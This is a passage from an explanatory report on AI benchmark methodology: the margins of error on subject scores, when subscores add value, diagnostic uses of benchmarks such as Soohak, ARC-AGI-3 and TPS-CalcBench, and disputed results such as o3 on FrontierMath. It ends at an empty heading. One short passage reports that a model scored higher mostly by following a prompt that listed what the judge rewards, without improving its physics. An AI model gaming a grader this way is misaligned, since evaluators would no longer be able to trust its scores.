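Dividing a benchmark into subjects leaves fewer items behind each score. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ items right, with one attempt at each, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

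and the usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that. For 24 items and a score of 50%, the standard error is 10.2 points and the margin is 20. For 269 items and a score of 60%, the margin is 6. So a probability score of 50% is compatible with anything from about 30% to 70%. These margins concern how well the model would do on other problems of the same kind, and they assume that the items are a random sample of such problems.

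Several attempts at each item narrow the margin somewhat. Let $p_i$ be the model's chance of solving item $i$. With $k$ attempts,

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\text{E}[\,p_i(1-p_i)\,]}{k}\right)$$

More attempts per item shrink the second term, which comes from the model's inconsistency, but not the first, which comes from differences between items. Suppose a model has a 90% chance on 12 of the 24 items and a 10% chance on the other 12. Three attempts per item would reduce its margin from 20 points to 17, and unlimited attempts would reduce it only to 16.

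Comparisons between two models are a little more precise than these margins suggest, because both are tested on the same items, so an unusually easy set tends to raise both scores. For two models that each score about 50% on 24 items, the margin on the difference is 28 points if their results on the same item are uncorrelated and 20 points if the correlation is 0.5.

With margins this wide, the leader will change from subject to subject even if one model is better at everything. Suppose there are nine subjects with 24 items each, and Model A's true score is 55% in every subject while Model B's is 50%. With the same correlation of 0.5, A has about a 69% chance of leading in any one subject. On average, B would lead in nearly three of the nine, and A would lead in all nine only about 3% of the time. A reader might conclude that B specializes in the subjects where it leads. With 269 items per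 subject, A would have a 95% chance of leading in each.

Luck also widens the gap between the best and worst of many models. Under the same assumptions, with one attempt per item, the best and worst of 18 equally good models would differ by about 26 points on 24 items. Soohak's 56-point gap on probability items is much wider than that, so the models do differ in ability, but luck probably accounts for part of the gap.

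Significance tests help only if evaluators account for the number of comparisons. Someone who compares two equally good models in nine subjects, using a 95% margin each time, has about a 37% chance of finding at least one false difference. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error rate by nine. For a subject with 24 items, it raises the required difference from 20 points to 28, and few leading models differ by that much.

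### When a subscore adds something

Educational testers call the scores on parts of an exam subscores, and they have studied for decades whether to report them. In *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011) divided the 30 mathematics and 30 science questions from an exam for elementary school teachers into three short exams of similar difficulty, each with ten questions from each subject. Thousands of people had answered all the questions, so the researchers could check whether a result on one short exam also appeared on the others.

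People's patterns of high and low subfield scores often did not repeat from one exam to another. On the first short exam, 384 people scored high in mathematics and low in science, and a teacher would have sent them to study science. On each of the other two exams, only 68% of them did better in mathematics than in science. Another 373 people showed the opposite pattern, and only about half of them repeated it. The first exam's science score had a correlation of 0.42 with the second exam's science score and 0.50 with the second exam's total. The second exam's total was therefore a better guide to the first exam's science score than the second exam's science score was, even though half of the questions in the total were about mathematics.

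Haberman (2005), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed a criterion based on this kind of comparison. A test-taker's true subscore is the average they would get over many equivalent versions of that part of the test. A subscore is worth reporting only if it predicts the true subscore better than the total score does. In symbols, the condition is

$$r_s > \rho^2 \, r_x$$

where $r_s$ is the reliability of the subscore, $r_x$ is the reliability of the total, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the true subscore and the true total. Reliability is the correlation between scores on two equivalent versions of a test. Each side of the inequality measures how much of the prediction error disappears, compared with guessing the average for everyone.

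Suppose a subscore has a reliability of 0.70 and the test's total score has a reliability of 0.95. If the true correlation is 0.95, the squared correlation times the total's reliability is $0.95^2 \times 0.95 = 0.86$. This is more than 0.70, so the subscore adds nothing. If the true correlation is 0.80, the product is $0.80^2 \times 0.95 = 0.61$, and the subscore is worth reporting. The break-even correlation is about 0.86.

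A subscore therefore has to be both reliable and distinct from the rest of the test. *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value* (Feinberg and Wainer, 2014) gives an example from a medical residency exam with six subscores. Two had the same reliability, 0.73. After correction for measurement error, one correlated at 0.97 with the rest of the exam and fell well short of the criterion, while the other correlated at 0.84 and narrowly missed it.

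Most subscores do not meet the criterion. Sinharay and colleagues describe a survey of 25 exams in which 16 had no subscores that met it and the other nine had only some. Simulations suggested that, to meet it, a subscore needs roughly 20 items and a corrected correlation with the other subscores below about 0.85. Edwards (2025), in *Book Review*, reports that fewer than one in four subscores were useful in a later survey of 36 exams. Edwards thinks the likely reason is that test makers have become good at building tests that measure a single ability.

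Soohak's minimum of 20 items per subject matches that rule of thumb, but the rule comes from exams that people take, and reliability depends on how much the test-takers differ. Suppose a group of models' true scores in probability have a standard deviation of 15 points. With one attempt at each of the 24 items, the reliability is about 0.68. For a group of close competitors with a standard deviation of 5 points, it is about 0.19. So the subject scores are much better for telling a small model from a leading one than for choosing between two leading ones.

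The criterion also describes test-takers as a group. If developers have trained most models on a similar range of subjects, the total will predict most of their subject scores well, but it could be badly wrong about a model trained mainly on geometry. An evaluator with a specific reason to suspect such a specialty should check the geometry score anyway, preferably with additional items.

### Whether subjects are the right categories

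Even a precise subfield score may be a poor guide if models' strengths and weaknesses don't follow subject boundaries. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) raise this objection to the subject categories of MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam. MMLU's designers put college biology under STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), although much of it is recall, and formal logic outside STEM, although it requires step-by-step inference. Paquin and Jain recommend that benchmarks report one index for retrieving facts and another for reasoning, alongside the total. Evaluators would compute each item's demands from its wording rather than its subject.

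An item response theory analysis of about 14 million answers by 1,000 open-weight models to MMLU's 14,042 items put the correlation between ability on STEM items and ability on the others at an estimated 0.965. With a correlation this high, a STEM score would need a reliability of about 0.96 to be worth reporting by Haberman's criterion, assuming the two abilities vary by about the same amount. A score based on MMLU's 3,153 STEM items could well reach that, but one based on 24 items could not.

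The practical difference between the two abilities seems small. A statistical model with two abilities predicted unseen answers better than a model with one, and the improvement was far too consistent to be luck. But adding the second ability raised the probability assigned to a typical answer by less than 0.04%. The two standardized abilities were nearly equal for most of the language models. A minority, such as Qwen2-72B, were clearly stronger in STEM, and the breakdown would be useful for those.

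Paquin and Jain also found that 11 of the top 50 models by total MMLU score (22%) were not among the top 50 on STEM items. This may matter to someone who picks a model for scientific work by its MMLU total, but the effect may not be specific to STEM. When they ranked the models on random sets of items of the same size, about 14% dropped out, and the difference between 14% and 22% could be due to chance. When they used random groups of whole subjects, 22% dropped out. Paquin and Jain acknowledge this and do not treat the figure as separate evidence for two abilities.

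The proposed replacement for subject categories also needs more support. The researchers measured nine features of each question's wording, such as the rarity of its words and the length of its chain of reasoning. Together these explained 3.3% of the variation in difficulty among held-out questions, while subject labels alone explained 13.5%. This doesn't prove that subjects are the better categories, because one subject may be harder than another without some models being especially good at it. Still, it is hard to recommend replacing subject scores with indices based on features that predict so little.

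Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, looked inside the models instead. They defined ten abilities, such as deductive reasoning and recall of facts, and had a language model write 2,000 questions for each. They used these questions to find the weights in a model that mattered most for each ability, and set about 1% of the weights in certain layers to zero. Then they measured how much the damaged model lost on ten well-known benchmarks:

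$$\text{impact} = \frac{\text{original score} - \text{damaged score}}{\text{original score} - \text{chance score}}$$

On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.3%. Removing weights tied to quantitative reasoning lowered its score to 74.2%. Removing weights tied to recalling details from a passage instead lowered it slightly more, to 73.5%. Scores on LogiQA, a benchmark of logical reasoning, depended more on reasoning about time and everyday causes than on deduction. Kim and colleagues conclude that labels such as "math" and "logic" do not adequately describe what these benchmarks measure.

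That conclusion seems right, but the individual profiles are less certain. The two effects on GSM8K differ by less than a point, and weights that matter for one ability may matter for others too. Kim and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the models' profiles agreed only moderately. A larger model might solve the same problems differently.

ADeLe is a more developed alternative to grouping items by subject. It rates what each item demands on 18 scales, which cover abilities such as reasoning, attention and comprehension as well as knowledge of different sciences. A written rubric defines the levels on each scale. A geometry problem might require a lot of reasoning but little factual knowledge. Evaluators then work out how a model's success rate falls as each demand rises.

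The ADeLe Team used these profiles to predict which items 15 models would solve. One test of such predictions is how often the method gives a random item that the model solved a higher chance of success than a random item that it failed. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. For GPT-4o, the method was right 88% of the time on new items from familiar tasks and 85% on unfamiliar tasks. Across all 15 models, it was right between 73% and 85% of the time on unfamiliar tasks. That makes ADeLe more promising than the nine text features, but the models in the study all date from before March 2025, and the team says the scales need updating for more powerful models.

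The team also compared what 14 benchmarks are described as measuring with what their items demand. For nine of them, including the SAT and the LSAT, the two did not overlap. The mismatch probably reflects vague benchmark descriptions as well as the items themselves, since someone had to translate each description into ADeLe's 18 scales.

BenchMIRT uses statistics to find abilities from patterns in scores. The ADeLe paper objects that such methods miss an ability if every model in the group has it, or none does, because scores won't vary with it. Choosing the scales in advance avoids this problem, but someone still has to choose them. The paper reports that the initial choice mattered less than expected, as long as researchers checked how well the scales predicted results. Subject categories need the same check. If number theory scores predict performance on new number theory problems better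 than total scores do, the category is useful, whatever mixture of abilities number theory requires.

### Making subfield scores more dependable

The simplest remedy is to require a minimum number of items per subject. With Soohak's cutoff of 20, a score of 50% can have a margin of error as large as 22 points. Reducing the margin to 10 points takes about 96 items, and reducing it to 5 takes about 384. Only three of Soohak's subjects have at least 96 items (geometry has 95), and none has 384. A benchmark designer who wants to make claims about particular subjects has to plan for this before collecting problems, perhaps by covering fewer subjects.

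Publishing intervals takes much less work. *How Are Subscores Reported?* describes score reports that show each result as a band, usually with a note that overlapping bands mean similar performance. The publisher of the Praxis teaching exam warns below its category scores that they rest on few questions and shouldn't be used for decisions without considering how imprecise they are. Benchmark publishers could easily do the same, although leaving out a score that nobody should use works better than printing a warning.

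Evaluators can also pool related subjects. Soohak's geometry and topology group has 175 items, enough for a margin of error of about 7 points. But pooling hides differences within the group. If rings and algebras shared a score with number theory, which has one of the highest averages in the table, that score would barely reflect that rings and algebras has the lowest. Pooling also can't produce a precise score for probability, because the whole probability and statistics group has only 25 items.

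A less drastic option is to combine the subscore with the total. Sinharay and colleagues describe an invented test-taker, Mary Poppins, who got 12 of 30 mathematics questions right, where the average was 19.4, but had a total score close to average. Her estimated true score in mathematics is 13.1 from her mathematics score alone, 18.3 from her total alone, and 14.4 from the best weighted combination. On that exam, the combined estimates were more accurate than either score alone in all four subjects, including the three whose plain subscores failed Haberman's criterion. The combined estimates are harder to explain, since Mary's mathematics result would partly depend on her reading. For AI models, they would also pull a true specialist's score toward its overall average, making the specialty look smaller than it is.

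The most useful step would be to publish a table of item-level results, showing each item's subject and split and whether each model's attempts at it succeeded. Ryan Burnell and colleagues made an early call for this in *Science* in 2023. Evaluators can publish such a table without revealing the questions. With one for Soohak, a reader could compare models on geometry within Mini alone, calculate proper margins of error for the differences between models, or regroup the items by the abilities they require. If readers searched through many groupings to find a model's apparent strength, they would still need to test it on new items.

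## Calling a benchmark a diagnostic instrument

Split and subfield scores show where a model loses marks, but not why. A test is diagnostic when the pattern of wrong answers points to a cause. Suppose a child never borrows when subtracting, but takes the smaller digit from the larger one in every column. The child gets 58 − 17 right (41) but answers 45 for 52 − 17 and 55 for 81 − 36. If half the problems on a worksheet need borrowing, the child scores 50%. A classmate who understands borrowing but makes careless slips on half the problems also scores 50%. A teacher who reads the answers can tell the two apart after a few problems, because the first child's method determines which problems that child gets wrong and what the wrong answers are.

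### Four uses of a test

| Use | Question | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | How much ability does the model have? | Items that represent the whole ability, and a margin of error |
| Ranking | Which model is ahead? | Items that separate the models |
| Certification | Is the model good enough for this job? | A pass mark, and evidence that models above it do the job acceptably |
| Diagnosis | What is going wrong? | Items that a model would fail for a known reason, and similar items without the difficulty |

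A benchmark can be good for ranking models and bad for diagnosing their weaknesses. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rated 158 benchmarks largely on qualities that matter for ranking, such as how well each one separates models and how much room it leaves for improvement. It also considered how widely developers of capable models report each benchmark. Humanity's Last Exam came first, despite the errors in its biology and chemistry answers. Errors in an answer key can leave a ranking intact if they lower every model's score by about the same amount, but they still undermine a diagnosis because a model may be marked wrong for a correct answer.

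Language researchers built diagnostic tests well before the current models. GLUE, a 2018 collection of language-understanding tests, came with a hand-written diagnostic set of sentence pairs labeled for features such as double negation. The GLUE leaderboard showed the diagnostic result in its own column and left it out of the average.

In 2019 McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built a test called HANS to check whether models used a shortcut, labelling one sentence as following from another because it reuses the same words. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", but a model using the shortcut will answer that it does. The shortcut gives the right answer on half the HANS items. A model that relied on it completely would score 100% on that half and zero on the other, but its overall score would be 50%, the same as guessing. BERT, a leading model of the time, came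 fairly close to that pattern. CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, turned the approach into a general method for writing tests. One type of test changes a detail that shouldn't matter, such as a person's name in a review, and checks that the model's answer stays the same.

### The risks that Soohak's authors name

Son and colleagues use the word "diagnostic" for something much broader. The last appendix of their paper, in the October 2026 version, includes a statement on Soohak's broader impacts that names four risks:

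- People may read too much into the results.
- Developers may concentrate on problems with a single whole-number answer, because those are the ones Soohak can grade.
- Embargoed problems may leak.
- Someone may use a single score inappropriately in a high-stakes decision about what a model can do.

The Soohak paper treats its benchmark as "one diagnostic instrument rather than a complete measure of mathematical ability". It documents the benchmark's limitations and reports each split instead of one headline score. The full dataset stays private for a time, while sample problems and the evaluation code are released.

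The embargo addresses leaks, and reporting by split addresses reliance on a single score. Nothing on the list does much about the limits of whole-number answers. Son and colleagues say separately in the same appendix that this format is becoming exhausted and favors subjects that naturally produce tidy numerical answers. They suggest proof-checking software and expert grading of selected problems as remedies, but Soohak uses neither.

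Only part of Soohak is diagnostic in the way the child's worksheet is. The Refusal split comes closest, because reviewers had found a flaw in each problem before any model was scored on it. A model that confidently gives a number either failed to detect the flaw or answered despite it. But the published results don't separate the types of flaw, which range from contradictions to missing assumptions. A model might also have detected a missing assumption and supplied the obvious one without saying so, which is a different fault from failing to detect it.

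It is much harder to tell why a model got a problem on the Challenge split wrong. It may not have known a theorem, made an algebra mistake, or run out of tokens. Most of these problems were included because other models had failed them, and nobody had to establish why those models failed.

Son and colleagues also call some subfields, such as convex geometry and probability, "the most diagnostic", meaning that they show the largest gaps between models. A large gap is useful for ranking models, but it doesn't explain what the weaker ones are doing wrong.

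The statement is also in some tension with Soohak's origins. The South Korean government paid about $550,000 for a test to use in an elimination stage of its AI contest. The organizers needed a test that was fair to different model families and stable enough to tell them apart over several rounds. Those are requirements for ranking, and the result matters a great deal to the contestants. Soohak may have been only one input to the contest, and a test built for ranking can still have diagnostic uses, but its problems were chosen to rank models, even if it is called diagnostic.

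### What a high score would leave open

Two better-known benchmarks were published with more specific statements about what a score shows. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) says that high accuracy on the exam would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions. It adds that high accuracy would not by itself suggest that a model could do research autonomously or that it was artificial general intelligence (AGI), because the exam contains structured academic problems and no open-ended research. The statement is useful because it gives both a conclusion that a high score would support and two that it wouldn't. It is also more credible because it was written when models were still doing very badly on the exam.

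ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games that come without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation says its benchmarks measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. But it has said since the launch that a near-perfect score would not prove that a model is AGI. It repeated this in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* after the model scored 99.9%, arguing that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals and don't represent how open-ended the real world is.

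Lukas Donkers, the first game developer hired for the project, considers low scores much more informative than high ones. In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, Donkers says that solving the benchmark wouldn't mean we have AGI, but that "you can be very confident that we don't" while it remains unsolved. If every AGI could solve the games, then a system that can't solve them isn't an AGI, but a system that can solve them may or may not be one.

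Deciding what counts as "can't" is difficult. The 99.9% came from a test setup that used OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations. In the standard setup, which is the same for every developer, the model's best score was 62.7%. Anyone who saw only the lower score would have concluded that the benchmark was unsolved and that AGI was therefore ruled out. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should also manage in the standard setup. That may be right, but it's an extra assumption about AGI, and confidently ruling out AGI from a low score depends on it.

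The foundation also says the games require four abilities: exploring, modeling the environment, choosing goals, and planning. A diagnostic report would show which of the four had failed. The score only compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people take, so a model that explores badly and one that plans badly can get the same score.

The recordings of play are much better for diagnosis. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays together with the models' written reasoning. Both models had scored below half a percent, so comparing their scores would have revealed almost nothing. Reading a model's reasoning had already been useful on an earlier ARC benchmark, whose puzzles are grids of numbers. In its reasoning, Gemini 3 referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses those colors, but the prompt had mentioned neither the colors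 nor ARC. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this strongly suggests the model had seen a good deal of ARC material in training.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A more systematic way to diagnose failures is to grade the reasoning separately from the answer. *TPS-CalcBench* (Zheng, Qiao and Huang, 2026) does this with 420 problems from a graduate textbook on hypersonic flight, which is flight above about five times the speed of sound. Engineers use such calculations to design heat shields. The researchers worry most about a model that reaches a plausible number with the wrong physics, because an engineer who checks only the number will trust it.

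They count an answer as right if it's within 10% of the reference value. A judge model then marks the reasoning on eight criteria, including choice of formula, consistent units, arithmetic, and stated assumptions. Each criterion gets a mark $s_i$ of 0, 1 or 2 and has a weight $w_i$, and the weights add up to 1:

$$S = 100 \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_i \, \frac{s_i}{2}$$

A score of at least 70 counts as sound reasoning. This puts each response in one of four groups. The figures are percentages of each model's scored responses, except in the last column, which follows from the others:

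| Model | Right, sound | Right, unsound | Wrong, sound | Wrong, unsound | Unsound share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 68.4 | 12.6 | 6.3 | 12.7 | 16 |
| GLM-5 | 62.1 | 14.3 | 7.1 | 16.5 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 58.9 | 13.8 | 8.4 | 18.9 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.7 | 11.9 | 9.5 | 22.9 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.6 | 14.3 | 11.9 | 26.2 | 23 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.3 | 9.5 | 7.1 | 69.1 | 40 |

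An ordinary benchmark would show only that GPT-5.2 got 81% right. The table also shows that the judge didn't accept the reasoning behind roughly one in six of those right answers. Knowing the type of error can also help in choosing a remedy, since a model that reasons soundly but makes a mistake at the end may only need a calculator.

Even this table is easy to over-read. Gemini 3 Flash has the lowest figure in the "right, unsound" column because it gets so few answers right, which doesn't make it the safest model. When it does give a right answer, the reasoning is unsound 40% of the time, compared with 16% for GPT-5.2.

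Correctness and soundness are strongly related in the table, although Zheng and colleagues describe them as independent and say the table confirms it. GPT-5.2's reasoning was sound on 84% of its right answers and only 33% of its wrong ones. If the two were statistically independent, about 20% of its responses would be right but unsound, instead of 12.6%. The table does show that neither grade can replace the other, which is enough to justify reporting both.

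One of the problems shows how a response can reach the right answer through bad physics. It asks for a proof that, at very high (hypersonic) speeds, the pressure coefficient on a body stops depending on the Mach number $M$ (speed as a multiple of the speed of sound). GPT-5.2 started from an equation for moderate supersonic speeds and stretched one coordinate, setting $y' = y\sqrt{M^2 - 1}$. The rewritten equation no longer contains $M$, so the model concluded that the flow doesn't depend on it. But the stretched coordinate still depends on $M$, and the original equation breaks down at hypersonic speeds. The judge gave the response 20 out of 100. Because the problem states the conclusion, any attempted proof would end there, and a grader that looked only at the conclusion would have accepted this one.

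It's less clear that every response in the "right, unsound" group is like this. Choice of formula has a weight of 0.20, so a response with the wrong formula and full marks for everything else would score 80 and count as sound. Full marks for formula, parameters, units and arithmetic add up to only 65 points, so a response that earned them could still count as unsound if it explained too little. In practice a wrong formula usually lowers other marks too, as it did in the proof. Still, the group mixes bad physics with poor explanation, and Zheng and colleagues go too far in describing all of it as physically unjustified reasoning.

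The marks for each criterion could separate the two, but the judge's output was often cut off, leaving 160 of GPT-5.2's 400 graded responses with only an overall score. The judge also makes mistakes. When a human expert marked 62 responses, chance-corrected agreement with the judge ranged from 0.68 to 0.82 across the eight criteria. On seven responses (11% of the sample, about the size of the group in question), the judge and the expert gave opposite marks, 0 and 2, on at least one criterion.

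A good diagnosis should also predict which treatment will work. Giving GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a calculator raised their average reasoning scores by only 2 to 3 points, which fits the view that arithmetic is not the main problem. Zheng and colleagues then fine-tuned a model on examples of choosing the right formula. Its score rose from 18 to 47 on viscous interaction, a specialized topic where models often chose the wrong formula, but by only 3 points on a standard topic where it already scored 78. Weak topics have more room to improve, and the training problems came from the same textbook, but the gains came where the diagnosis predicted.

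A third experiment is less convincing. The researchers gave models a seven-step procedure that told them to state assumptions, check plausibility and interpret the result, all of which the judge rewards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 7 points, about five of them from those three criteria, while its mark for choosing the formula barely moved (from 1.62 to 1.64 out of 2). The model scored higher mostly because the prompt told it what the judge rewards. Clearer assumptions help an engineer who reads them, but they don't correct errors in the physics.

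### Whether the label changes anything

An obvious objection to all these statements is that disclaimers are easy to make. Soohak's is in an appendix, while the paper's title describes an evaluation of "research-level math capabilities", even though its own human trial found that the benchmark mainly rewards contest-style reasoning. Zheng and colleagues warn in their introduction that a single number confuses competence with luck, but their abstract gives the range of a single number, the average reasoning score, which they call the KPI.

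A benchmark's name can do more damage than a paper's abstract because it is repeated with every score. ARC-AGI was originally called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a fair description of a collection of abstract puzzles. The newer name implies the conclusion its creators warn against, and in 2025 ARC Prize wrote on its website that the benchmark "measures general intelligence". After OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the first version, *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked whether the result was evidence of intelligence or the benchmark was a poor measure of it, a question that would have seemed odd about a corpus of puzzles. Humanity's Last Exam has the same problem, and Phan and colleagues explain in their discussion that it is far from the last benchmark for AI.

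Calling a benchmark diagnostic can still matter if it changes what designers publish. It did for GLUE, whose diagnostic column didn't count toward the leaderboard average. ARC Prize now reports clearly labeled results from both test setups, so readers of the leaderboard can see how much the setup matters. Soohak does this only partly. Its abstract and main results table give no overall total, but an appendix still includes the three composite scores. For TPS-CalcBench, taking the label seriously would mean leading with the four groups and dropping the KPI.

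Statements about how a benchmark should be used also need to be specific enough that someone could violate them. Almost any use of Soohak is compatible with calling it "one diagnostic instrument". If the statement were "do not cite the Challenge score as evidence of research ability", a reader could identify an announcement that violated it. Designers can't stop others from averaging the splits, but anyone who does then has to justify the weights.

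There is very little evidence on whether any of this affects readers. Nobody seems to have published the obvious experiment for AI benchmarks, in which people would see the same result with and without a caveat, or with a total and with splits only, and then say what they think the model can do. The case for changing what designers publish is therefore mostly common sense, since readers can skip a caveat but can't quote a total that wasn't published. Announcements that quote Soohak after its public release may provide a small test of this.

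## How developers and model users read scores

Readers can take a test setup into account only if someone has published it, and few people seem to do so. Reuel and colleagues, who proposed the five-level address for scores, also audited the information that comes with the scores in their collection, which covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organizations.

### What comes with a published score

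The audit checked for the minimum details someone would need to rerun a test. For an ordinary benchmark, these are the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum response length. For agent benchmarks, they also include the software around the model and the plan and limits of the run. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of these details. The length limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%.

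Both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported results for 180 pairings of a model with a benchmark. On average, the developers' records contained 0.0% of the basic settings, compared with 16.6% for the outside evaluators' records.

These figures describe a database, which may be missing settings that a developer reported in a footnote. Missing information is a bigger problem for another of the audit's results, that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation Reuel and colleagues wanted. Much of this documentation would have come from benchmark cards, which are automatically generated summaries, but only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card. The median benchmark probably had none, so the 10.7% partly reflects how few cards existed.

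Disclosing more about how a model was tested isn't difficult. Epoch AI publishes the whole prompt on its FrontierMath page, along with the limit of 1,000,000 tokens per problem and a rule that forces the model to submit an answer once it has used 660,000. Readers can then at least ask whether a larger token budget would have raised the score.

In an audit of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had a result reported by only one party. That party usually seems to have been someone other than the developer. Results reported only by the developer made up 15.1% of the total for agent benchmarks, 12.5% for general ones and 0.8% for safety ones. The lack of a second measurement for most scores is a bigger problem than developers reporting their own results.

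When several parties did report, the rate of disagreement depends on which scores are counted. Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of scores in which different organizations had used the same metric, and the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of them (51.9%). Among all of the roughly 900 pairings with more than one party, the share was 7.2%, perhaps because many of those pairings have no two scores on the same metric to compare. Concluding that half of all AI scores fail to replicate would be over-reading. The 5% threshold also ignores chance, and on a 30-question contest such as AIME, a difference of two questions is enough to cross it.

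### A quarter of FrontierMath, or a tenth

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath. Earlier models had solved no more than 2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI later tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10%, according to Gülen (2025) in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, dates the results to April 18, 2025.

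Both numbers could be correct, because the tests behind them differed. Epoch AI, quoted in *Behind the Numbers* (2025), suggested that OpenAI might have used more powerful software around the model, more computation, or a different set of problems. An earlier version of FrontierMath had 180 problems, and Epoch AI used a later one with 290.

The new problems alone probably can't explain the gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If the later set kept all 180 and o3 solved none of the 110 new ones, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or about 16%.

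Computation probably mattered more. OpenAI's December results gave a range of scores, and the upper end became the headline, although the lower end matched Epoch AI's score. The forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* includes, in a later edit, a comment from Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI, who said that OpenAI's results came from drastically longer reasoning time than users could get.

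The model had also changed. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes ARC Prize as saying that every released version was smaller, in terms of computation, than the prerelease version it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimized the released o3 more for speed and practical use. The 25% score therefore came from a model and a setup that customers could not buy. According to *Behind the Numbers*, Meta admitted the same month that it had promoted scores for a version of a model that differed from the one it gave developers.

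OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI explains in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the funding. OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset of the problems. None of this shows that o3 was trained on them, and the other differences could account for the gap. Separate scores for the problems OpenAI can and can't see would be a direct check.

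Both o3 scores also came from a dataset with many faulty problems. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Some of o3's correct answers may therefore have counted as wrong in both tests.

The argument over 25% or 10% is out of date because newer models score far higher. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4 on the corrected problems. OpenAI later announced a score of 98% on Tier 4 for GPT-6 Astra.

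The name FrontierMath is also used for a much harder test. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of them open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four systems solved none. A claim that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on "FrontierMath" and a claim that it scores 3% could therefore both be true.

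Readers can over-read the 3% as easily as the 98%. Each system had a budget of $300 per problem and had to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. AI systems had already settled several open problems under other conditions, including the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI system disproved in May. Adamczewski and Bloom built their test because announcements of such results omit how many problems the systems tried. They cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who observed that people announce successes and keep quiet about failures.

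### One model, two setups

Every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize, as quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

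OpenAI's two previous results show a similar gap:

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games only) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

On the standard setup, which is the same for every developer, a model can carry forward only the notes it saves during a game. The adapted setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. GPT-6 Astra scored higher on the adapted setup even though its runs cost less. ARC Prize puts their cost at $19,000, compared with $26,000 on the standard setup.

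OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* points out that ChatGPT and the company's coding product, Codex, already use both features. That is a fair argument for customers of those products, because the standard score measures the model without features they already have. Someone choosing between suppliers needs either the common setup or an adapted run for each supplier, because they would learn very little from comparing one company's 100% with another's standard score. ARC Prize says the two setups "answer different evaluation questions."

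OpenAI was less careful in its launch material. The opening of *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" but does not name the setup. ARC Prize published both the 99.9% and the 62.7% scores the same day, so readers could look up the lower one.

Some of the criticism gave the newer model too little credit. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (a harness is the software around a model) is right that the software made a large difference. But the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with the same two features switched on. The games were different, so the comparison is rough, but the newer model must account for a lot of the gap of more than 60 points.

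The adapted setup is also no longer useful for tracking progress. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the adapted score rose by 0.1 points and the standard score by 7.6. A reader who followed only the headline score would think almost nothing had changed.

### A benchmark retired by its maker

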